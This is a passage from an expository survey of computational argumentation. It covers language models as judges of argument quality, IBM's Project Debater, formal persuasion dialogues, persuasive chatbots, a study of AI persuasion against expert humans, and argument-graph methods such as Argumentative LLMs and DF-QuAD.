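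Models can also accept fallacies. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) tested this with about 2,000 items and found that even advanced models deferred too readily to appeals to authority. A system could therefore flag the bridge letter for citing engineers, yet back down when someone cites an unqualified authority against it.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also skip the schemes and ask a language model which of two arguments is better. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, did this with 12 open models and almost 14,000 comparisons that crowdworkers had already made. They turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument i a strength γᵢ such that:

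probability that i beats j = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, agreed with the crowdworkers' choices with a kappa of up to 0.49. Its rankings correlated with theirs at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure. Only one person judged each pair, so we can't tell from the data whether a second person would have agreed with the first more often than the model did.

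Other studies suggest that people often disagree about such comparisons. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates chose the more persuasive of two legal arguments and agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, when guessing would have produced about 90. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed on which argument was more persuasive 56 per cent of the time, while a model agreed with the majority 72 per cent of the time, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because a majority vote averages out individual quirks. In a fairer test, which compared the model and one person at a time with everyone else, the model did at least as well as the person in 84 per cent of comparisons.

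Agreement among models is weaker evidence. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three models scored legal reasoning about human rights cases. Agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was (alpha) was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people. The models' scores correlated with the people's average at only 0.16 to 0.33, so the models seem to share standards that people don't. However, the people's average is itself unreliable. If each person's reliability was about 0.09, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with that average at only about 0.48.

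*BriefMe* (2025) reports a more favourable result from scoring the quality of ratings given to legal summaries. A model judge's ratings scored an average of 4.6 out of 5, while human assessors' ratings averaged between 2.4 and 4.2. However, Ajjour and colleagues found that judging quality was the hardest of the five argumentation skills they tested in language models. Inconsistent human labels may partly explain this.

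A model judge's choice can also depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which argument comes first. When Singh and colleagues used a model to check their examples, they guarded against this by running each comparison in both orders. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't help, because a judge that always chose the first argument would give the same answer every time. Ocampo and colleagues' models gave different answers across three runs in fewer than 8 per cent of cases, but that doesn't rule out a preference for one position.

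Wachsmuth et al. (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, found a length bias in a collection of human-rated arguments, so a model could match those ratings partly by preferring longer arguments. Developers can test for this by padding an argument with repetition and checking whether its score rises.

### Why a proof is easier to check

Mathematicians can check a proof without asking anyone how convincing it is. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a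 language in which a computer can check every step. The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. OpenAI, which announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, also wrote out its results in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

People can trust such a proof without reading its millions of lines, but they do have to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians mean by it. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Lean's mathematical library. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof uses, which shows whether the author has assumed anything extra.

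Everyday arguments differ in two ways that matter here. Their premises are uncertain, and uncertainty adds up even when every step is valid. If a valid argument has premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the most that its validity guarantees is:

probability of the conclusion ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

If a valid argument has three premises, each with a probability of 0.9, its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.7. With ten such premises, the guaranteed minimum is zero. The conclusion may still be likely, but validity alone doesn't show it.

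New facts can also defeat an everyday inference without contradicting any of its premises, as the repair does in the bridge letter. In the logic of proofs, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows after someone adds another premise. New facts therefore cannot make a proof that has passed the check fail it later.

Given the premises and the three defeasible rules from the ASPIC+ example, a checker can still confirm that the bridge letter's case for closure stands, but not that the engineers were right or that the rules cover every exception. There is also no agreed list of axioms for everyday argument, so a language model that only had to satisfy the checker could add "the city should close the bridge" as a premise.

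The system should therefore report its verdict together with the premises it relied on, who supplied them and which critical questions remain unanswered. It should also recalculate whenever the facts change. If somebody finds the record of the June inspection, the argument based on the missing inspection no longer holds, the repair again counters the engineers' finding, and the same checker rejects the case for closure.

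## What else does a system need to take part in a debate?

A solver can reach a verdict on the bridge letter without an opponent. In a debate, a system also has to follow what its opponent says, decide which points to answer, and choose its own arguments in limited time. IBM's Project Debater is the fullest historical test of argument mining as one stage of such a system.

IBM began the project in 2012. In February 2019 the system debated Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, on whether to subsidise preschool. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the format. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing speech of up to two minutes. Natarajan won because he gained more of the audience's votes during the debate.

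### The four modules of Project Debater

Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that a single neural model could handle a whole debate, so they divided the work among four modules.

The mining module draws on about 400 million newspaper articles. Before any debate, it splits them into sentences and indexes these by their words and by the concepts, people and places they mention. Once it has the motion, the proposal under debate, it retrieves sentences that are likely to contain a relevant argument, and neural models rank them. It searches for claims, which are short statements with a clear stance on the motion, and for evidence, which are single sentences that give some indication of whether a claim is true. It then classifies each claim and piece of evidence as for or against the motion. It can also search for arguments on related topics, such as multi-party systems when the motion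 is about the two-party system in the United States. The module collects material for both sides so that the system can prepare for what its opponent may say.

Another module holds general arguments that people wrote, or that a program extracted and people then edited. Bar-Haim, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in Debating Technologies*, give the example of the black market. Banning almost any product may create one, which makes the product less safe and attracts criminals, so the argument can be used in many debates. A classifier selects the groups of arguments that suit the motion. The module also contains quotations, analogies and ready-made counterarguments.

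The rebuttal module has to work out what the opponent said. According to Bar-Haim and colleagues, this is harder than handling a short voice command because speakers often spread an idea over several sentences that are not next to each other, or only allude to an argument. The system also has to pick out the most important points from several minutes of speech.

Project Debater makes the task easier by predicting the opponent's claims. It compiles a list of them from the mined material, the store of general arguments and, for a few motions, a debate website. It then converts the opponent's speech to text and checks which of these claims appear in it. The system replies to a claim from the store with the counterargument that people paired with it, and to a claim from the newspapers with mined evidence that mentions similar concepts and takes the other side. It has no specific answer to an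 argument it didn't predict, although certain words, such as "harmful", can trigger a general reply that people wrote in advance.

The last module assembles the speeches using fixed rules. It removes repetition, groups similar arguments into paragraphs, gives each paragraph a theme, and fits everything into a template. An opening speech starts with a greeting and a general view of the issue, followed by general arguments from the store and then the mined arguments.

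### Sentences with a stance

Project Debater mined single sentences and labelled each with a stance on the motion. It did not build argument graphs or use a solver. Castagna and colleagues consider mining the only part of the system that uses computational argumentation. Bar-Haim and colleagues describe work on parsing argument structure as complementary to their own.

The bridge letter shows that stance labels don't record which statement answers which. On a motion to close the bridge, the engineers' finding and the missing inspection would both count as "for", and the repair as "against". Suppose the opponent says that the cracks were repaired. Both "for" statements take the opposite side and mention similar concepts, so the system could reply with either. The missing inspection answers the opponent, but repeating that engineers found cracks ignores the repair. In a graph, only the missing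 inspection would have an arrow to the repair.

Project Debater therefore tests a more modest use of argument mining than reasoning with mined graphs: supplying a speaker with relevant material. It does not test whether a machine can do that reasoning.

### How well it debated

The vote in the 2019 debate is a poor measure of the system's ability. Before the debate, 79 per cent of the audience favoured subsidies and 13 per cent opposed them. Project Debater, which argued for subsidies, could win over at most 21 per cent of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87 per cent.

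Slonim and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 78 other motions. First, 15 annotators rated opening speeches without knowing where each one came from. On average, Project Debater scored higher than every automatic baseline, including speeches by the language model GPT-2, and lower than expert human debaters. The baselines are now very old, so the results show only how Project Debater compared with other systems at the time.

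Another, more informative baseline used speeches made by joining together arguments that Project Debater's own mining module had found and people had confirmed were valid and on the right side. These speeches scored lower than Project Debater's own, even though nobody had removed the mining mistakes from Project Debater's. Much of the quality of Project Debater's speeches therefore seems to have come from the general arguments and the way the system arranged its material.

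In a test of fuller debates on 78 motions, 20 annotators read an opening speech by Project Debater, an opposing speech by a human expert, and the system's reply. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that Project Debater had performed decently. The average rating was at least 4 on 50 motions and above the neutral score of 3 on 75.

This is a good result for a system of that period, but the test was easier than a live debate. The expert's speech responded to another person's opening speech, so the system faced no criticism of its own arguments. Nobody answered its second speech either, and no human debater took the system's place for comparison.

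The speeches on these motions contained the following material:

| Material | Share of the words |
|---|---|
| Mined arguments | 41.8% |
| General arguments from the store | 27.0% |
| Stock phrases | 17.6% |
| Replies to the opponent | 11.3% |
| Statements of the opposing claims | 2.4% |

Mining supplied the largest share, but the general arguments and stock phrases together made up 44.6 per cent. People had written or edited most of that text in advance. The replies used both mined evidence and prepared text, so the table doesn't give the full contribution of either.

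### What went wrong

Slonim and colleagues analysed the system's errors on a separate set of 36 motions. The most common errors each affected a single passage, where the system put an argument on the wrong side, included off-topic material, or used a sentence that made no sense outside its original article. Such errors appeared in almost all the debates, including the best ones.

A few of these mistakes need not ruin a speech, because its arguments are largely independent. If one sentence about preschool is off-topic, the others may still be good. But in an argument graph, a single wrong link can reverse the verdict on the main claim, as it did in the bridge letter.

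More serious errors affected a whole speech and occurred only in the lowest-scoring debates. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, the system brought up arguments about livestock. On a motion against subsidising athletes, it offered several arguments about athletes' health but only partly addressed whether subsidies were a good policy. Each sentence might have matched the topic reasonably well, but the speech as a whole missed the point of the debate.

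The system also produced much less content in the weakest debates, an average of 793 words compared with 1,496 in the strongest, and the largest gap was in mined arguments. Some topics receive little newspaper coverage. The system also required each piece of text to pass several strict confidence thresholds, which kept out many errors but also much relevant material. If five independent checks each let through 80 per cent of good sentences, only about 33 per cent of good sentences would reach the speech (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

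Length may explain some of the difference in scores, since people tend to rate longer arguments more highly. But a speaker who has to fill four minutes also needs enough material.

### Rules for moves and a record of commitments

Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, reviews formal dialogue systems in which two or more participants try to resolve a difference of opinion. Each system has a protocol that sets which moves a participant may make at each point. It also records each participant's commitments, which are the statements they have publicly accepted and not withdrawn.

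These are the most common moves, with their effects and usual replies:

| Move | Effect on the speaker's commitments | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a statement | adds the statement | ask why, claim the opposite, or concede |
| Ask why | none | give a reason, or retract the statement |
| Give a reason | adds the premises and, in some systems, the conclusion | ask why a premise is true, or concede it |
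| Concede a statement | adds the statement | none |
| Retract a statement | removes the statement | none |

Some protocols also let a participant answer a reason with a counterargument. Suppose the resident who wrote the bridge letter meets a council member:

| Move | Resident's commitments | Council member's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The resident claims that the city should close the bridge. | closure | none |
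| 2. The council member asks why. | closure | none |
| 3. The resident gives the reason that engineers found cracks. | closure, cracks found | none |
| 4. The council member concedes that engineers found cracks. | closure, cracks found | cracks found |

The council member can now object that the repair makes the finding a poor reason for closing the bridge. The objection adds the repair to their commitments and leaves the concession in place, as an undercut should. If the council member later says that the engineers found nothing, the system can detect the contradiction. Some protocols forbid this, while others require the speaker to resolve the contradiction if the other side demands it.

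In one kind of persuasion dialogue, the record also determines the outcome. The resident wins if the council member concedes that the city should close the bridge, and the council member wins if the resident retracts that claim.

Commitments can also help with unstated premises. In some systems, a speaker who gives a reason is also committed to the statement that if the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The resident would be committed to "if engineers found cracks, the city should close the bridge", and in some protocols the council member could challenge that directly. The system does not have to infer which more specific premise the resident had in mind.

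A protocol can prevent some bad reasoning. An early system by the philosopher Jim Mackenzie has a rule against arguing in circles. If the resident supports a claim with a reason, and the council member challenges both, the resident can't answer by repeating the original claim. But the same system allows participants to exchange unrelated claims. Many protocols also allow one side to keep asking "why?" forever, unless the premises have to come from a fixed body of knowledge.

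Prakken keeps commitments separate from beliefs, since a defendant may claim innocence in court while knowing they are guilty. Some protocols, however, restrict what participants may say based on their beliefs, and a solver could be useful here. For example, a software agent with a "thoughtful" attitude may claim something only if it has an argument for it that Dung's grounded rule accepts. An agent with a "confident" attitude needs only some argument for the claim, even if a stronger one defeats it. Researchers disagree about whether such requirements belong in the protocol, because the other participants can't inspect an agent's beliefs to check that it has complied.

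The right protocol also depends on the purpose of the conversation. Persuasion has a winner and a loser, but a council may prefer deliberation, in which participants decide together what to do. A resident who concedes a good point about ambulances would then be helping the council decide.

These systems usually start with moves that somebody has already labelled. In ordinary speech, a council member might say, "Fine, there were cracks, but that was months ago." To update its record of commitments, a program has to recognise the concession and the objection in that sentence and work out what each one refers to, so it still needs to detect arguments.

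### Choosing an argument for a particular listener

A protocol determines which moves are allowed, but a participant still needs a strategy for choosing among them. In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) developed a chatbot that bases this choice on a model of the listener. It argues about university tuition fees in Britain, which were £9,000 a year, and always takes the side the user opposes. Its arguments come from graphs the researchers built. Users choose their objections from a menu, so the program doesn't have to interpret free text.

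One of the model's two parts estimates how strongly the user believes each argument, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had 80 people rate each argument and used the ratings to estimate how beliefs vary across the population. An average alone can be misleading. For the argument that everyone should contribute to universities because they benefit the economy, the estimated average belief of about 0.46 suggests near-indifference, but it combines a large group with middling views and a smaller one whose views are mostly extreme.

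The other part predicts what the user cares about, such as fairness or employment. The researchers asked 110 people to rank these concerns, then trained a program to predict a new user's preferences from a short personality test and facts such as age.

The chatbot prefers arguments that address the user's more important concerns. In a debate about the bridge, suppose it could reply with an argument about safety or one about cost, and the model predicts that 70 per cent of people like this user rank safety higher. The score for a reply is 1 minus the share who prefer the concern it leaves out:

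score for safety = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

score for cost = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3

A reply can also affect what the user says next, so the chatbot looks further ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs also use. It simulates one way the dialogue could continue to its end and scores it on the user's concerns and their predicted belief in the chatbot's position. It repeats this 1,000 times, concentrating on the most promising replies, and chooses the best reply. Slonim and colleagues had argued that open debate has too many possible moves for such game-playing methods. Hadoux and colleagues could use one because their graphs and menus limit what either side can say.

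In their trial, 126 people talked to this chatbot and 119 to a version that chose its counterarguments at random. Everyone rated their opinion of the fees before and after the chat on a scale from −3 to 3. The average change was 0.162 with the tailored version and 0.139 with the random one. Only the first change was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two versions differ, and a gap of 0.023 on a six-point range is tiny. About 52 per cent of the people who used the tailored version moved toward its position, compared with 49 per cent for the random version. The share who moved away was also higher with the tailored version, at 41 per cent compared with 37.

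The trial also suggests that a position accepted under Dung's rules may not persuade people. In 83 per cent of the tailored dialogues, the chatbot answered every objection the user raised, so the rules would count its position as accepted, but many of the users were not persuaded. Among the dialogues where the chatbot left no objection unanswered, the average change was larger for the random version (0.203) than for the tailored one (0.165). Hadoux and colleagues had expected a gap between formal acceptability and persuasion, so they did not use Dung's rules to predict what people would believe.

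### Letting people type their own arguments

In 15 per cent of the tailored dialogues, the user at some point disagreed but found no suitable objection on the menu. Chalaguine and Hunter (2020), in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, let users type their arguments instead. Their chatbot, which defended the same fees, used a graph of 1,288 arguments collected from the public. It looked for the argument in the graph worded most like the user's and replied with one of its counterarguments. If it found no good match, it used one of seven default arguments that people had voted the best.

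One version of the chatbot chose a counterargument at random, while another chose one that addressed the same concern as the user's argument. Fifty people talked to each version. Of those who talked to the version that considered concerns, 23 moved toward the chatbot's position, compared with four for the random version. More people also found all its arguments relevant (31 compared with 21). However, 10 felt that it had addressed all their points, compared with 13 for the random version.

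This effect is much larger than the one Hadoux and colleagues found on the same topic, but it should be treated with caution because the groups were small. The researchers also used chats with the random version to train the other one, so the two groups did not take part under the same conditions at the same time. The graph played a limited role too, supplying only five of the 12 arguments the chatbot gave in an average chat. The other seven were defaults.

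People supplied the arguments and attacks for both of these chatbots. Castagna and colleagues' survey lists 19 argumentation-based chatbots, counting closely related versions as one. Four of them, including Project Debater, use argument mining. Only one of the four also reasons over the arguments it extracts, and it explains film recommendations using arguments from reviews. None of the 19 combines mining with a formal dialogue protocol.

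## Have language models made argument mining unnecessary?

In 2021, Slonim and colleagues thought that a single neural model for a whole debate seemed implausible. They also placed debate outside AI's "comfort zone", where humans still prevailed, and thought that substantial progress would need new methods. They based this on a comparison with games such as chess and Go, which have a clear winner and in which a program can often measure the value of a move. A program can also win a game with moves that nobody understands, whereas a debater has to convince an audience with arguments it can follow. Finally, game programs could learn from huge collections of recorded games, but no comparable collection of structured debates existed.

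Language models learned from ordinary text, so the lack of structured debates turned out not to be an obstacle. Within five years they were more persuasive in written conversation than expert debaters, without separate modules for mining, rebuttal and speech construction.

### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting data. The experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

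In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a person or an AI arguing for the proposal, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Compared with that group, people who talked to the persuasive AI moved about 13 points further toward the proposal. Human persuaders had a smaller effect, as the table shows.

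| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over coached debaters uses only the AI's results from the same experiment, so the last row doesn't add up to quite the same total as the others.)

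The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn cash bonuses. The researchers then coached 43 of them with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly human message length and speed. Without those limits, the AI was ahead. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds.

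The remaining experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

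Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### What persuasion leaves open

The AI and the debaters never faced each other. Each talked separately to members of the public, who could object but were not trained to find weak points. So the experiments don't show that AI would beat a champion in a debate like the one between Project Debater and Harish Natarajan. They also covered only text conversations between strangers, and people may be more persuasive face to face or with friends.

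The results show that a language model can produce relevant arguments and reply to objections without being given an argument graph. They provide much less evidence about whether its reasoning is sound, because the researchers told each model which side to defend, so it never had to work out which side was right. For example, a model told to argue for closing the bridge would have the same task whether or not anyone had inspected the repair.

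The AI's advantage also seems to depend partly on how many claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. People were also poor at noticing errors, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether the listener thought their partner had made things up.

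But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' checkable claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive.

Slonim and colleagues had thought it implausible that a debater could win with a strategy the audience didn't follow. A listener who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes can follow each sentence but has little chance to check the claims or see which ones matter. An explicit graph could help by showing which few claims the conclusion depends on, so that someone can dispute them.

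### Asking the model to write the graph

Freedman and colleagues get such a graph from the language model itself, with no text to mine. Their method, called Argumentative LLMs, decides whether a claim is true in these steps:

1. The model writes a short argument for the claim and another against it. It may decline if it finds no convincing argument.
2. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, which gives up to seven statements including the claim.
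3. The model rates how compelling each argument is, from 0 to 100 per cent. This becomes the argument's base score.
4. The claim gets a base score too, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate that the claim is true.
5. DF-QuAD, the gradual semantics used earlier for the bridge letter, calculates the claim's final strength. The program accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

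One example is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model's argument in favour, that the works were once controversial, gets a score of 0.85. Its argument against, that precise historical records are lacking, gets 0.70. The claim ends with a strength of 0.75, so the program labels it true.

The formula implies that the claim started at about 0.7. From a neutral start of 0.5, it would have reached only 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575. The two arguments almost cancel out, so most of the final confidence comes from the model's initial estimate, and the graph contains no reason for that estimate.

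The same pattern appears in the accuracy results. Freedman and colleagues used three sets of 500 claims, one based on common misconceptions, one on questions that take several steps to answer, and one on medical exams. The table compares their method with asking the model for an answer directly and with asking it to reason step by step first. The graphs in this comparison contain one argument on each side.

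| Model and claims | Direct answer | Step by step | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, model scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as step-by-step prompting. That conclusion is fair when the model also scores the claim. When the verdict depends only on the arguments, the method is 4 to 12 points less accurate in these tests than asking the model for a direct answer.

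### Merging several models' graphs

One model may overlook an argument that another would think of. Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, therefore had three small open models write arguments about the same claim, up to three each, and merged the results into one graph. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, then scored the arguments for relevance, factual accuracy and ambiguity, and DF-QuAD produced the verdict. They used the same three kinds of claims:

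| Method | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 0.724 | 0.642 | 0.570 |
| Merged graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.760 |
| Merged graph, GPT-4o mini scores the claim | 0.837 | 0.804 | 0.733 |

The last row shows the best result for each set of claims. GPT-4o mini did slightly better on two sets with the small models' arguments than without them. It did worse with them on the medical claims, perhaps because the small models lacked the medical knowledge to write useful arguments.

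Letting GPT-4o mini score the claim raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average. No other design choice that Ng and colleagues summarise, such as adding another layer of arguments or combining similar ones, changed accuracy by much more than one point. So here too, a large part of the accuracy comes from a score that the graph doesn't show the reasons for.

The merged graphs gave more predictable accuracy than unstructured debates, in which two small models argued and GPT-4o mini judged. When Llama and Phi debated common misconceptions, accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.84 depending on which model spoke first and which side each took. The merged graphs for the same pair scored about 0.82, slightly below the best debate, but a developer wouldn't have to know in advance which arrangement worked best.

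### A harder test on real debates

These experiments used models that are now old, and most of the claims were about facts that a model might already know. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on six collections of real debates, including ChangeMyView discussions, US Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about whether to delete an article. The model read each debate and answered a yes-or-no question about its outcome, such as whether the petitioner won, for a total of 2,186 questions.

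Han and colleagues also developed their own method, which builds the graph around the people in the debate. The language model reads what each speaker said and writes an argument from that speaker's point of view. It then writes further arguments supporting and attacking those. The method scores each argument's quality separately from how well it bears on its target, and DF-QuAD computes the result.

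| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argumentative LLM | 64.6% |
| Direct answer | 74.4% |
| Step-by-step answer | 75.6% |
| Majority of five answers | 76.4% |
| Speaker-based graph, neutral start | 74.8% |
| Decision model alone | 77.0% |
| Speaker-based graph, starting from the decision model's score | 78.4% |

(The decision model is a separate program that gives scores to a fixed set of possible answers. All the graphs here have two layers of arguments.)

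The Argumentative LLM did almost ten points worse than a direct answer. Building graphs around the speakers recovered most of that loss. The speaker-based method reached 72.4 per cent even with the same neutral start and single combined score for each argument as the Argumentative LLM. Some of the difference may come from graph size, since a debate with more than two speakers also produces a larger graph.

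However, the speaker-based graph with a neutral start was only as accurate as asking the model directly. The best version of the graph improved on the decision model's own answers by 1.4 percentage points, or about 31 questions out of 2,186. It helped most when the decision model's confidence was low. When confidence was at least 80 per cent, the graph corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 33.

One comparison comes close to a direct test of whether structure helps a language model, and it found only a small gain. When Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the texts of the generated arguments and asked it to decide, it was 73.9 per cent accurate. Adding the links between the arguments, the scores and the decision model's estimate raised this to 75.1 per cent. With a single layer of arguments, the same additions made almost no difference. DF-QuAD, a fixed formula, reached 78.4 per cent from the same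 information.

These questions are about who won, and an audience or a court may not favour the side with the better argument. The results therefore measure how well each method predicts people's decisions, which is only indirectly related to sound reasoning.

### Correcting a verdict

A graph may be worth having even if it adds little accuracy, because people can see what led to a verdict and change it. Freedman and colleagues call this contestability. They point out that a user can tell a chatbot it made a mistake, but nothing guarantees that the correction will work as intended.

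They prove that DF-QuAD gives two such guarantees. Call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the main claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. Then:

- Raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the strength of the main claim, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
- Adding a new pro argument never lowers the strength of the main claim, and adding a new con argument never increases it.

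In one example, the program wrongly labels a claim false because an argument against it has a score of 0.9. A user notices that this argument is fallacious and lowers its score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true.

The guarantees cover the direction of a change but not its size. In the DF-QuAD version of the bridge letter, the closure had a strength of 0.6875. Suppose a council member adds the argument that an independent engineer has inspected the repair, which attacks the statement that nobody has. This new argument is connected to the closure through three attacks, so it is a con argument. It lowers the closure's strength to about 0.66 if its base score is 0.5, and to 0.625 if its base score is 1.

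The closure stays above the 0.5 threshold even if everyone is certain about the inspection, because it starts at 0.5 and nothing in that graph attacks it directly. No correction further down can push it below its starting point. The council member would have to lower the closure's base score or add a direct attack on it, and a right to correct the graph is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which corrections can change the result.

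The same guarantees apply when a user is mistaken. If somebody gives a false argument a high score, DF-QuAD will move the verdict in the direction that argument favours. An organisation using such a system would need rules about who may change a score and what evidence they must give.

Several successors from 2026 try to make the graphs easier to question. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, have several language models discuss a question as experts and turn the discussion into graphs. The program then deletes one link at a time and recalculates the result. The influence of a link is:

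influence = strength of the main claim with the link − strength without it

For the bridge letter, the earlier table of mining errors shows the closure's strength with each link missing. Removing the finding's support for the closure changes the result three times as much as removing either attack, so a council with time to check only one link would do best to check that support.

Other successors change how the verdict works. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) keeps the claim's neutral start and allows a verdict of "uncertain" as well as true or false. *ART* (2026) describes a tournament in which every supporting argument competes with every attacking one. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) aims for corrections that apply beyond a single case. According to Han and colleagues, it uses reusable graphs based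 on policy documents to do this.

Researchers have mostly not tested whether people benefit from any of this. Freedman et al. and Jin et al. both left user studies to later work, so their papers don't show that people find more mistakes with a graph than with an ordinary written explanation.

### Generated graphs and mined graphs

An Argumentative LLM avoids most of the errors that a mining program makes. It writes each argument as a reason for or against a particular statement, so it doesn't have to find boundaries, links or labels in existing text. Its arguments can still be false or irrelevant, and one written to support a claim may not actually support it.

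In exchange, the graph no longer represents only what someone said. Pirozelli and colleagues illustrate their mining system with a textbook argument about a college. The writer says a teacher will have to pass all the students, because any who fail would drop out and the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. The writer adds that things might be different if academic merit came first, but the director has called financial balance the institution's absolute priority. The system's graph contains these reasons and, in a different colour, premises the writer left unstated, such as that the teacher has to follow the board's priorities.

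If somebody asked a language model for arguments for and against passing all the students, it might write about fairness to those who studied hard or the value of the degree. Those could be better arguments, but they would misrepresent the writer, whose point is about money.

| | Generated graph | Mined graph |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the arguments | the model's own knowledge | a text that somebody wrote |
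| Typical error | a false or irrelevant argument | a missing or wrongly linked argument |
| How to check it | compare it with the facts | compare it with the text |
| Question it answers | Is there a good case for this? | What case did this person make? |

A mined graph may also need checking against the facts before anyone acts on it. But if the writer made a false statement, including it in the graph is not a mining error.

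Some systems are between the two. Han and colleagues' speaker-based graphs start from what people said, but the model may add reasons from its own knowledge. Another of their methods treats passages from web pages as arguments. When two passages contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other. Dung's grounded rule then selects the acceptable passages, and a language model answers the question using all of the passages and the information about which were selected.

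In one case, the question was whether a very hot pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article below it explained that retching and vomiting had caused a tear. Given only the passages, DeepSeek answered "yes". The program gave the article's text a credibility score of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline and the grounded rule rejected the headline. With this information, DeepSeek correctly answered "no".

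With ten passages per question, the grounded rule accepted every passage in 73 to 94 per cent of questions, depending on the collection, so it often added no information. Han and colleagues therefore used the graph only when the rule rejected a passage. This scored 0.2 to 3.1 points higher than giving DeepSeek the passages alone. An earlier method, ArgRAG, uses a gradual semantics to compute the verdict from retrieved passages. It scored lower than DeepSeek with the passages alone in all six comparisons, by up to about 16 points.

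### Does the graph show why the model answered as it did?

Freedman and colleagues describe their graphs as faithful explanations. This is true of the final verdict, because DF-QuAD calculates it from the graph and anyone can repeat the calculation. But the graph doesn't explain why the model gave an argument a score of 0.85 and not 0.6, or why the model gives the answer it does when asked directly.

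On the medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85 per cent of the time when it answered directly, but the graph with a neutral start was right 74 per cent of the time. The graph's verdict must therefore have differed from the direct answer on at least 11 per cent of the claims. At least in those cases, the graph can't fully explain why the model answered as it did.

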